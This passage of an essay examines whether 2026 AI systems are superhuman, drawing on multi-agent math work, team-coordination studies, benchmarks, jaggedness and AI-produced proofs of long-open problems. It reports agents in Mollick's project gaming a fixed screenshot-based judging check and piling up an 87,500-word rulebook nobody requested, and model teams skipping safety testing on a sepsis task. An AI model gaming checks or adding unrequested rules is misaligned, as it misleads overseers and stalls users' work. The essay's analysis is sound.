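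OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It at first conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way.

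The two sides also disagree about a meeting on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name off the paper, and that someone from OpenAI responded to the prospect of a public complaint by asking, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and says it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

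The earlier human work is less disputed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. According to Quanta Magazine, the outside force they used was not smooth enough for the prize problem, and both AI-assisted efforts fixed this. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also stresses that OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem in a completely different way from Buckmaster and Alpöge, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs.

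It is hard to tell from this history how much the number of agents mattered. A promising strategy already existed, which made each attempt more likely to succeed. The model was new and unusually capable, and people decided where to send the agents and what to tell them. OpenAI's account reports no trial with fewer agents on the same problem, so we don't know whether 1,000 agents would have failed or only taken longer. The problem was well suited to running many copies, though, because a computer could check the final proof.

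### How teams of copies fail

Teams of copies often do worse than one copy on more ordinary work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

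Each team had one manager and eight programmers, who were each responsible for part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but 5 points or less for two weaker models. The teams' programs also saved money by treating fewer patients, so a lower safety score doesn't necessarily mean less skilful programming.

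But the teams often reached that compromise without any agent examining its consequences. The researchers attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts, tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix a harm they noticed. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for less of it on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that second task, at 3 points, so a team's behaviour on one task is a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

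Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The study covers only Claude models, and teams of other models may behave differently.

Paliskara and colleagues studied a different arrangement, a team in which each agent serves its own user and the users share a limited resource. They compared such teams with a single coordinator that served every user. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their computing jobs. A coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other and 7% for a team whose agents could not.

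Adding agents also didn't add a proportional amount of work, because a smaller share of agents did anything in larger teams. The share fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Messages helped only if agents read them in time. In another setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order almost always received the request, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of the Opus 5 teams' failed runs into successes.

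Better-organised teams could even outperform the coordinator. In a simulated clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%, but it might also have improved with them, so the comparison isn't quite fair. And because these agents served users with competing wishes, their failures may be weak evidence about the Navier–Stokes agents, which were all working on the same proof. Still, both studies suggest that what a group of copies can do depends heavily on how somebody organises it.

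### Neither a faster clock nor a better single mind

A fast enough mind can replace many copies by doing their work in turn. One agent writing at the same rate would have needed about a hundred years of nonstop work to do 880,000 agent-hours, and an agent 10,000 times faster would have needed 88 hours. Copies can't replace speed in the same way, because they don't shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. They are therefore a poor fit for weak superhumanity, in which one mind does everything faster.

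Many copies of a model don't obviously amount to strong superhumanity either. If a sped-up person could do each copy's share in turn, the group has done nothing that a fast enough human-quality mind couldn't do. Yet Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists as essential features of strong superhumanity that "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and that a self can grow or shrink to suit a problem. It also suggests that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many cooperating parts.

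Language models have some of these features. Operators can copy them freely, and OpenAI enlarged its Navier–Stokes effort when the problem began to look promising. But its 10,000 agents did not merge. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 per agent, with each agent sending one every 20 minutes. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, agents likewise could not see each other's reasoning and learned what others had done only from messages and shared files. Human colleagues work similarly. If copies could merge, so that all of them immediately knew whatever one learned, a group might be able to consider more of a problem at once than any single mind could. It would then be harder to settle Vinge's test by imagining one person doing the parts in sequence.

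Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence" describes many copies running together better than either of Vinge's terms, but it sets a very high standard across many domains. The Navier–Stokes proof was an extraordinary result in one domain, where there was an existing strategy to build on and a computer could check the answer. Teams that do worse than a single agent at sharing a budget are well short of Bostrom's standard.

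## Broad knowledge and uneven reasoning

The 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes equations were copies of one model, so they all had the same knowledge of mathematics. Each presumably also had a good deal of knowledge about tax law, Portuguese grammar and organic chemistry, which was no use for the problem. No mathematician has that much unrelated knowledge, but a language model does because its developer trained it on so much text.

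### How much a model has read

Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person who read 240 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 2.5 billion words in 60 years. Reading as much as Llama 3 was trained on would take about 4,500 such lifetimes, or 270,000 years. Developers of the leading models rarely publish how much text they train on today.

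Language models don't retain everything in their training text. One version of Llama 3 has 70 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 140 gigabytes. Its training text would fill roughly 60,000 gigabytes, so the model can't have kept most of it word for word. Models are much better at recalling facts that appear in many texts than facts that appear in only one.

It is debatable which of Vinge's labels this breadth supports. One view is that breadth is only the result of fast reading during training. A person could have read the same text in 270,000 years. A model trained for three months reads it about a million times as fast, which is also Vinge's factor. On this view, a broad model is a weakly superhuman reader.

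But the model reaches that rate through many copies reading in parallel, rather than as one fast reader. Developers spread the text over thousands of chips, where each copy of the unfinished model processes a different part. After each step, the machines average the copies' adjustments, so every copy learns from what all of them have read. This merges the copies, whereas the Navier–Stokes agents could only send each other messages. Vinge listed merging among the features of strong superhumanity.

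The other view is that no single human mind could hold and combine so much, however long it had. Vinge's remark about the tape loop supports this. If a mind that never grows in capacity has nothing new to think after a few thousand years, it would gain little from the remaining 260,000 or so. A sped-up person could answer most questions of fact by keeping notes and looking things up. Combining facts from notes is harder, because the person has to suspect that two facts are related before looking for both. So a model's store of facts, which most tests of knowledge measure, looks like the weak form, and an ability to connect distant facts would be better evidence for the strong one.

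### What breadth is worth on tests

Google-Proof Q&A is a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. Graduate students using Google scored about 70% inside their own field and 34% outside it, according to the website 4o4-ai's summary of a 2026 essay by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. The best AI systems scored 94%.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much breadth contributes. On a test that draws equally on the three sciences, a student who specialises in one of them would average about 46%. Three students who each answered the questions in their own field would get 70%. Breadth therefore accounts for 24 points of the model's lead over one student, and the model beats the three specialists by another 24 points. Its lead over the specialists could come from better reasoning or from deeper knowledge within each field.

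Humanity's Last Exam has a much wider range, with about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. The score was low partly because the organisers chose questions that the models of the time got wrong. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives its score as 74.2% with tools such as web search, which must account for some of the rise. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in Artificial Analysis' tests on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The exam has no useful baseline for a single person, since nobody has studied more than a few of its subjects in depth.

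Medical diagnosis takes several steps, and it allows a direct comparison with people. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft gave the same simulated cases to its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and to generalist physicians. Both had to make a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, so they also had to decide what was worth knowing. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or arguing against the leading diagnosis. Another model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

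According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians, who could use reference materials, got 36%. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, so the lead shrank from 47 points to 33, as one would expect if much of it came from broader knowledge. The journal's hard cases often involve rare diseases that a generalist may never have seen and would in practice call a specialist about. But the system still did much better on ordinary emergencies, which physicians see all the time. Simulated cases also leave out examining the patient and noticing what the patient doesn't mention.

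A model with broad knowledge is less useful if it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that lets models decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

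Suppose that two models each have the knowledge to answer 60 questions out of 100. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. If the second does so on only 4%, fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. The models have the same amount of knowledge, but a user can rely on only the second without checking. Gemini 4 Argon's result also means that language models in late 2026 don't have to guess often.

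### Jaggedness and finished work

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and how hard people find a task often doesn't predict how well the system will do. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's description of the leading models of April 2025 as a "Jagged AGI". Mollick considered them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that users often needed human expertise to find out which tasks the models could handle.

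In a December 2025 essay that Velikov summarises in *The Shape of AI*, Mollick argues that a very capable system still can't automate a whole workflow if it fails at one critical step. If a project has 20 parts and a system does each of them well 95% of the time, independently of the others, it does the whole project well only 36% of the time. If it always fails at one part, it never finishes the project, however good it is at the other 19.

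The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Reviewers judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the original study passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

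The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, still fell short of the professional on more than half the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But different freelancers did those projects, each in a trade they had practised. A single freelancer who had to do animation, architecture and data analysis might well score below the model's 41.3%. The model is therefore worse than a group of specialists, but possibly better than any one of them across the whole set.

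### A reasoning gap that closed in 2026

For several years, the clearest evidence that models reasoned worse than people came from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet started. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge. People can solve them without training, while models that could pass professional exams used to fail.

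Language models now score highly on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Small systems have also improved. In the foundation's contest for programs that work offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to testing learning from experience. It consists of small games without instructions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player has to work out what the actions do by trying them, and guess what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player used on each level with the number people needed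 when they first played the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch. ARC Prize lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each unfamiliar game into logical rules and tracking the state of play in its own shorthand.

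The software around the model made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, with summaries once the record grew long. According to The Decoder, the official test had discarded that reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison between companies fair. It now tests models both with its standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and with a second one that preserves the reasoning itself.

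| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The second set-up, which lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, is fairer for comparing models with people because the human players could remember theirs. In that set-up, ARC-AGI-3 no longer shows a gap between the best models and people, so the scores from spring 2026 are out of date as evidence of a limit of language models. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that would require new ideas.

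The lower scores are still evidence about memory. A person who works out how a game behaves remembers it without extra effort. A model's weights don't change while it plays, so it loses whatever it learns once that is no longer in the text it can read. ARC-AGI-3 tests this over a single game, but a job lasts for months or years, and after a year an employee knows which shortcuts are safe and which colleague to ask. An agent can get something similar from written notes, but then a person or another agent has to decide what to keep and what to discard.

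### Where Claude Fable 5.2 still falls behind experts

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a long project with Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models. It defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer. By that standard, Mollick judged in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. The remaining gaps were no longer simple errors or made-up facts, and Mollick found them harder to describe.

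The model had considerable strengths. Mollick asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. There were apparently no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that ran the first time. It also wrote a business plan that Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have found impressive from a team of MBA students.

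The gaps showed in a project on poetry. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a university course with 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick asked Fable to recreate it as something fun. The first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, accurate but joyless. After Mollick complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself. Mollick and other AI models found no major factual errors in the final site.

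凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on Mollick's tests, covers the later stages of the largest project. Fable led teams of agents that built 328 animated 3D worlds in two days. The quality varied, and three teams had independently made a cyclone of circling animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. According to the headline, Claude responded by writing itself 87,000 words of rules.

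The agents turned "polish" into a contest. A new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, with other agents as judges. Teams soon learned to improve only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning there was an 84-section handbook that Mollick never asked for. The agents added a rule for each new problem and never removed one. After 12 days the handbook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and reading it took up much of an agent's working memory. Getting one world approved took about a day, and output had dropped to around ten worlds a day.

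Mollick then had Fable assemble a separate team of agents to review the process as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for Mollick to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day with most of the quality checks still in place.

The agents in this project recorded what they learned from experience in the handbook. They were good at adding to it but did not recognize that it had become a burden. A research paper that Fable wrote for Mollick had the same problem. At first reading it was better than Mollick expects from a second-year doctoral student, but the model answered every criticism by adding another analysis and cut nothing, until the paper was 182 pages long. Both projects had critics and checkers throughout, which found and patched faults, but 凤凰网 reports that none of them ever assessed whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no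 longer any fun.

People behave like this too, as Mollick points out, so producing a bureaucracy doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence. Mollick's vague instruction to "polish" may also have contributed. The evidence is one person's account of one model, with no human team doing the same work for comparison. The education writer Stephen Downes, in the commentary *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), calls the account convincing about how capable AI has become, but Downes could not afford to use Fable enough to test any of it. Mollick's account also doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in November, which may do better on some of these points.

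Still, the model failed in the same way on the course website, the paper and the handbook. It did the work well but misjudged whether the result was what anyone wanted. Mollick thinks that knowing when one's own work isn't good enough is a large part of being an expert.

### How a model can fail at the easy version of a task

Language models can sometimes do a difficult task but fail at the easy version, which people rarely do. To find out why, the journalist Aatish Bhatia built a small model, described in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026). He used the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

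Bhatia invented a language with a token for each tile, one for the empty square and one for "solved". A sentence in this language lists the contents of the 16 squares of the starting board and then the tile that moves at each step. An ordinary solving program generated a million such sentences from random starting boards. Bhatia then trained a model of the same type as the one behind ChatGPT only on these sentences, to predict the next token.

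The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and in 2,996 cases out of 3,000 it played exactly the teacher's moves. It could not have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and it was trained on a million. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. In both cases it gave its first mistake a probability of over 97%.

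The training data explains this. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the expected number in a million random boards is about a third. The model had therefore probably never trained on an easy starting board. Every solution passes through easy positions at the end, but in training these always came after a long list of moves. What the model learned about the last few moves apparently depended on everything that came before them.

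People find a board easy if it takes few moves, but this model did better on boards that resembled its training data, which were the ones that took more moves. Large language models train on far more varied text, so their gaps are harder to predict, and we can't tell from a model with one narrow skill how often they fail in the same way. The example suggests why so many famous failures have disappeared. A developer could probably fix Bhatia's model by adding some boards that take few moves to its training data, and the developer of a commercial model can do something similar once people publicise a failure.

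Mollick's examples may be harder to fix this way. A program can check whether a tile puzzle is solved or code runs, so developers can produce and score millions of practice problems. It is much less clear how to score whether a paper should have stopped at 40 pages.

### Comparing the spread of people and models

Mollick's tests had no human comparison group. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with people. It covers 15 functions in four groups: metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. One item tests whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In another, the model must work out where one character in a story thinks a second character believes a turnip is.

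Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 14,381 items and gave a selection of 153 questions to 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers. The range of scores across functions averaged 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. The researchers conclude that human performance is much more stable.

These two numbers measure how much minds differ from each other on the same ability, not how jagged a single human mind or model is across abilities. For each function, the range is the gap between the best and worst of the three human groups, or of the 18 models. The range would be large if each mind were perfectly even but at a different level, and it would be zero if the minds were all identical, however jagged they were.

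The comparison is also uneven because each human score is an average of 12 people, while each model score comes from one model. Suppose that individual people differed as much as the models did, and that scores followed a normal curve. The best and worst of 18 individual scores would typically be about 3.6 standard deviations apart. The best and worst of three 12-person averages would be only about half a standard deviation apart, because averages vary far less. The models' range would then be about seven times the human range, even though individual people and models varied equally. The published ratio is 4.8, so these figures give no reason to think that people are more uniform than models. The 18 models also ranged from the small Claude 3 Haiku of 2024 to GPT-5, which adds to their spread.

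The results for separate abilities are more relevant to jaggedness. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat all three human groups on 9 of the 13 functions that people could be tested on. But even the lowest-scoring human group scored 18.1% above the median model on metacognition and 50.6% above it on self-awareness. Part of the self-awareness gap comes from the scoring. After a pilot, the researchers fixed people's score at 100% for recognising their own writing and left out two of the four self-awareness functions because these don't transfer to people. One metacognition measure is a questionnaire on which test-takers rate themselves.

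None of the 18 models is newer than 2025, so the study can't show that current models have the same weakness. Newer evidence is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of guessing in November 2026 suggests a poor sense of what it doesn't know, whereas Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses. Mollick's trouble with Fable concerns how well it judges the quality of its own work, a kind of self-assessment that AwarenessBench doesn't measure.

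### The missing human-equivalent mind

Calling a model weakly superhuman requires saying what kind of human mind it is a faster version of. Mollick compares Claude Fable 5.2 to a good MBA team when it writes business plans and to a promising doctoral student when it writes research papers, but each comparison fails on other tasks. The model can answer three-quarters of Humanity's Last Exam, which no doctoral student could do, even with a search engine. Its research paper also ran to 182 pages, and most doctoral students would have noticed theirs getting that long.

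Human experts are uneven as well. Plenty of brilliant researchers write papers that are too long, and Vinge was willing to count a very one-sided machine as a human equivalent. If "human-equivalent" only means equal to a person on balance, a model's surplus of knowledge might make up for its lack of judgment. But showing that it does requires a way to weigh one against the other, and Vinge's essay doesn't provide one. Running a model faster wouldn't make its mix of abilities more human either, since a faster Fable would just have filled its handbook sooner.

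The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further and argues that the comparison rests on a wrong premise. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike human ones. She thinks researchers don't yet have adequate ways to measure it, and suggests adapting methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. Bhatia's puzzle model supports her view on a very small scale. Its score on random boards wrongly suggested that it could finish a nearly solved one, as a person with that score could.

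Further progress is unlikely to produce a human-equivalent model, at least for long. Such a model would need all of its abilities to be near the human level at the same time, and models' abilities have been passing that level one by one. In March 2026 the best models could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, but by September, less than six months later, one of them was more efficient than the median person on nearly every level of the test. Factual knowledge had passed the human level years earlier, and judgment about when a piece of work is finished had still not reached it by November 2026.

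## Whether recent discoveries show a better mind

Mathematics is easier for a model that can't judge when a research paper is finished, because a computer can check whether a proof is complete. In the two weeks from 20 November 2026, AI systems settled three problems that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. These results are the strongest candidates yet for Vinge's strong superhumanity, which requires a mind to do what no human mind could do at any speed.

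Nobody can test whether a sped-up person would have made the same discovery, so the evidence has to be indirect. It helps to know how much the model searched. If it tried thousands of approaches before one worked, a faster person could have done the same, but if it went nearly straight to the answer, it may have seen something that people miss. It also matters whether the main idea was new to experts or came from their usual tools. An argument that experts still couldn't follow after years of study would suggest a kind of thinking that people lack.

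### Three problems and their solutions

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers, for reasons that are well understood. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula must predict the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, to within about 1.1 million.

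On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Tristan Buckmaster on fluid equations, released a proof made with an internal Claude model. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of similar functions. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, without an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

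Lean's users certified the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the code compiles and that its theorem is exactly the hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean. Several independently written checking programs also accepted the proof. A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms it too.

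The invariant subspace problem concerns linear transformations, such as rotations and stretches. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation keeps at least one line in place. It may move points along that line but not off it. The line is an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use such subspaces to break a transformation into simpler pieces.

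With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no such line. For example, one transformation moves every entry in an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero in front. Only the list of all zeros turns into a multiple of itself. But any list that begins with a zero still begins with one afterward, so those lists together form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every transformation of a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary geometry, has an invariant subspace if it stretches by a limited amount.

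On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a transformation with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits an internal research model with the result, and that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The Lean version of the proof passed three separate checkers.

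The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that any space that can be matched continuously with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in six papers dated 4 December. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but never smoothly, and include a Lean proof of the main result. Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–2003 answered the original Poincaré conjecture, which is a different question.

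### Why the age of a problem settles little

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but its age doesn't show that people couldn't have proved it or that proving it took a strongly superhuman mind. At Vinge's speedup of a million to one, a human mathematician could do 167 years of thinking in 88 minutes. Fermat's Last Theorem was open even longer, for more than 350 years, before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s without AI.

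A person may already have been working towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams describes a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If he or somebody else can repair it, a human mind at normal speed will have been enough to prove the hypothesis, but if nobody can, we will know only that one attempt failed.

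The fact that the proof came as a surprise is also weak evidence of a better mind. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast for a solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and still about 2035 just before the announcement. Those forecasts were about the date, so a human-quality mind that suddenly ran much faster would also have beaten them.

### How much searching the models did

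The best figures come from a smaller result in August 2026. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but as a by-product it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Mathematicians took from 1974 to 2020 to raise that minimum from one third to 41.6%. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) reports that the search used 31 million output tokens and that the technique could not have produced a full proof.

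That is about 23 million words. At 19 words a minute, a person would need about ten working years to write them, which is a long time for one theorem but much less than a career. OpenAI's agents wrote over 4,000 times as much on the Navier–Stokes equations. Specialists had probably spent more than ten years between them on the old record, so the amount of work alone doesn't easily explain the August result. The model must also have selected promising approaches or used helpful information that the specialists didn't have.

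It still tried many things that failed. Anthropic published a list of more than a dozen approaches, apparently from the same search, with verdicts such as "no-go" and "no escape". Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one agent through three and a half hours of work, in 54 messages. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object differently and reached its result by a route its instructions hadn't suggested. Good human researchers work in much the same way, but usually more slowly.

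Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from 6 October to 16 November, so the search for the November proof was roughly limited to about six weeks. The length of the proof is a poor guide to the amount of searching. If a line of Lean averages ten tokens, the 17 million lines contain 170 million tokens, more than five times the entire August search, but the 76,000-line version contains fewer than a million. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted letting the text grow partly as a joke and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

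### How new the ideas were

Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a relative of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, called function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The aim there is to show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, if a repeated zero counts as often as it repeats. So if there are N solutions and the polynomial has a zero that repeats m times at each of them, then

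N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D ÷ m

With D = 1,000, a polynomial with single zeros allows up to 1,000 solutions, while one whose zeros each repeat ten times allows at most 100. The method is powerful because of this repetition, which mathematicians call multiplicity.

Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but they can't differentiate a whole number in the ordinary sense. Alpöge and Claude replaced differentiation with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested the chain's length, which is about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a thousand links for a sum up to a million. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge predicted that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

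Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge, who planned to combine two different ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided the model to the right comparable situation. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI had announced in October. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together with earlier AI results to build on, and nobody has shown that the model would have found it without Alpöge.

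Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both familiar to specialists. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports from a very early analysis that the proof appears to use the full power of recent work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with highly symmetric functions. One entry on Anthropic's list concerns a "theta tower" and is marked "no escape", so theta lifts may have been among August's failures. If so, the model had already tried a similar tool and given up on it, and by November Alpöge and Claude had found a new use for it.

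According to Williams, Terence Tao thought in March 2026 that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The chain of theta lifts looks more like a new connection. But Alpöge is not a neutral judge of how surprising it is, and Williams thinks the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

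The other recent proofs also have human precedents. Mathematicians had already found transformations without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself describes Claude's transformation as a stack of tiny shifting blocks, and shifts like the one that moves a list to the right are standard examples in the subject. John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, though every method that worked in higher dimensions failed in four. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Tao writes that it uses one of the approaches experts expected, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies close by.

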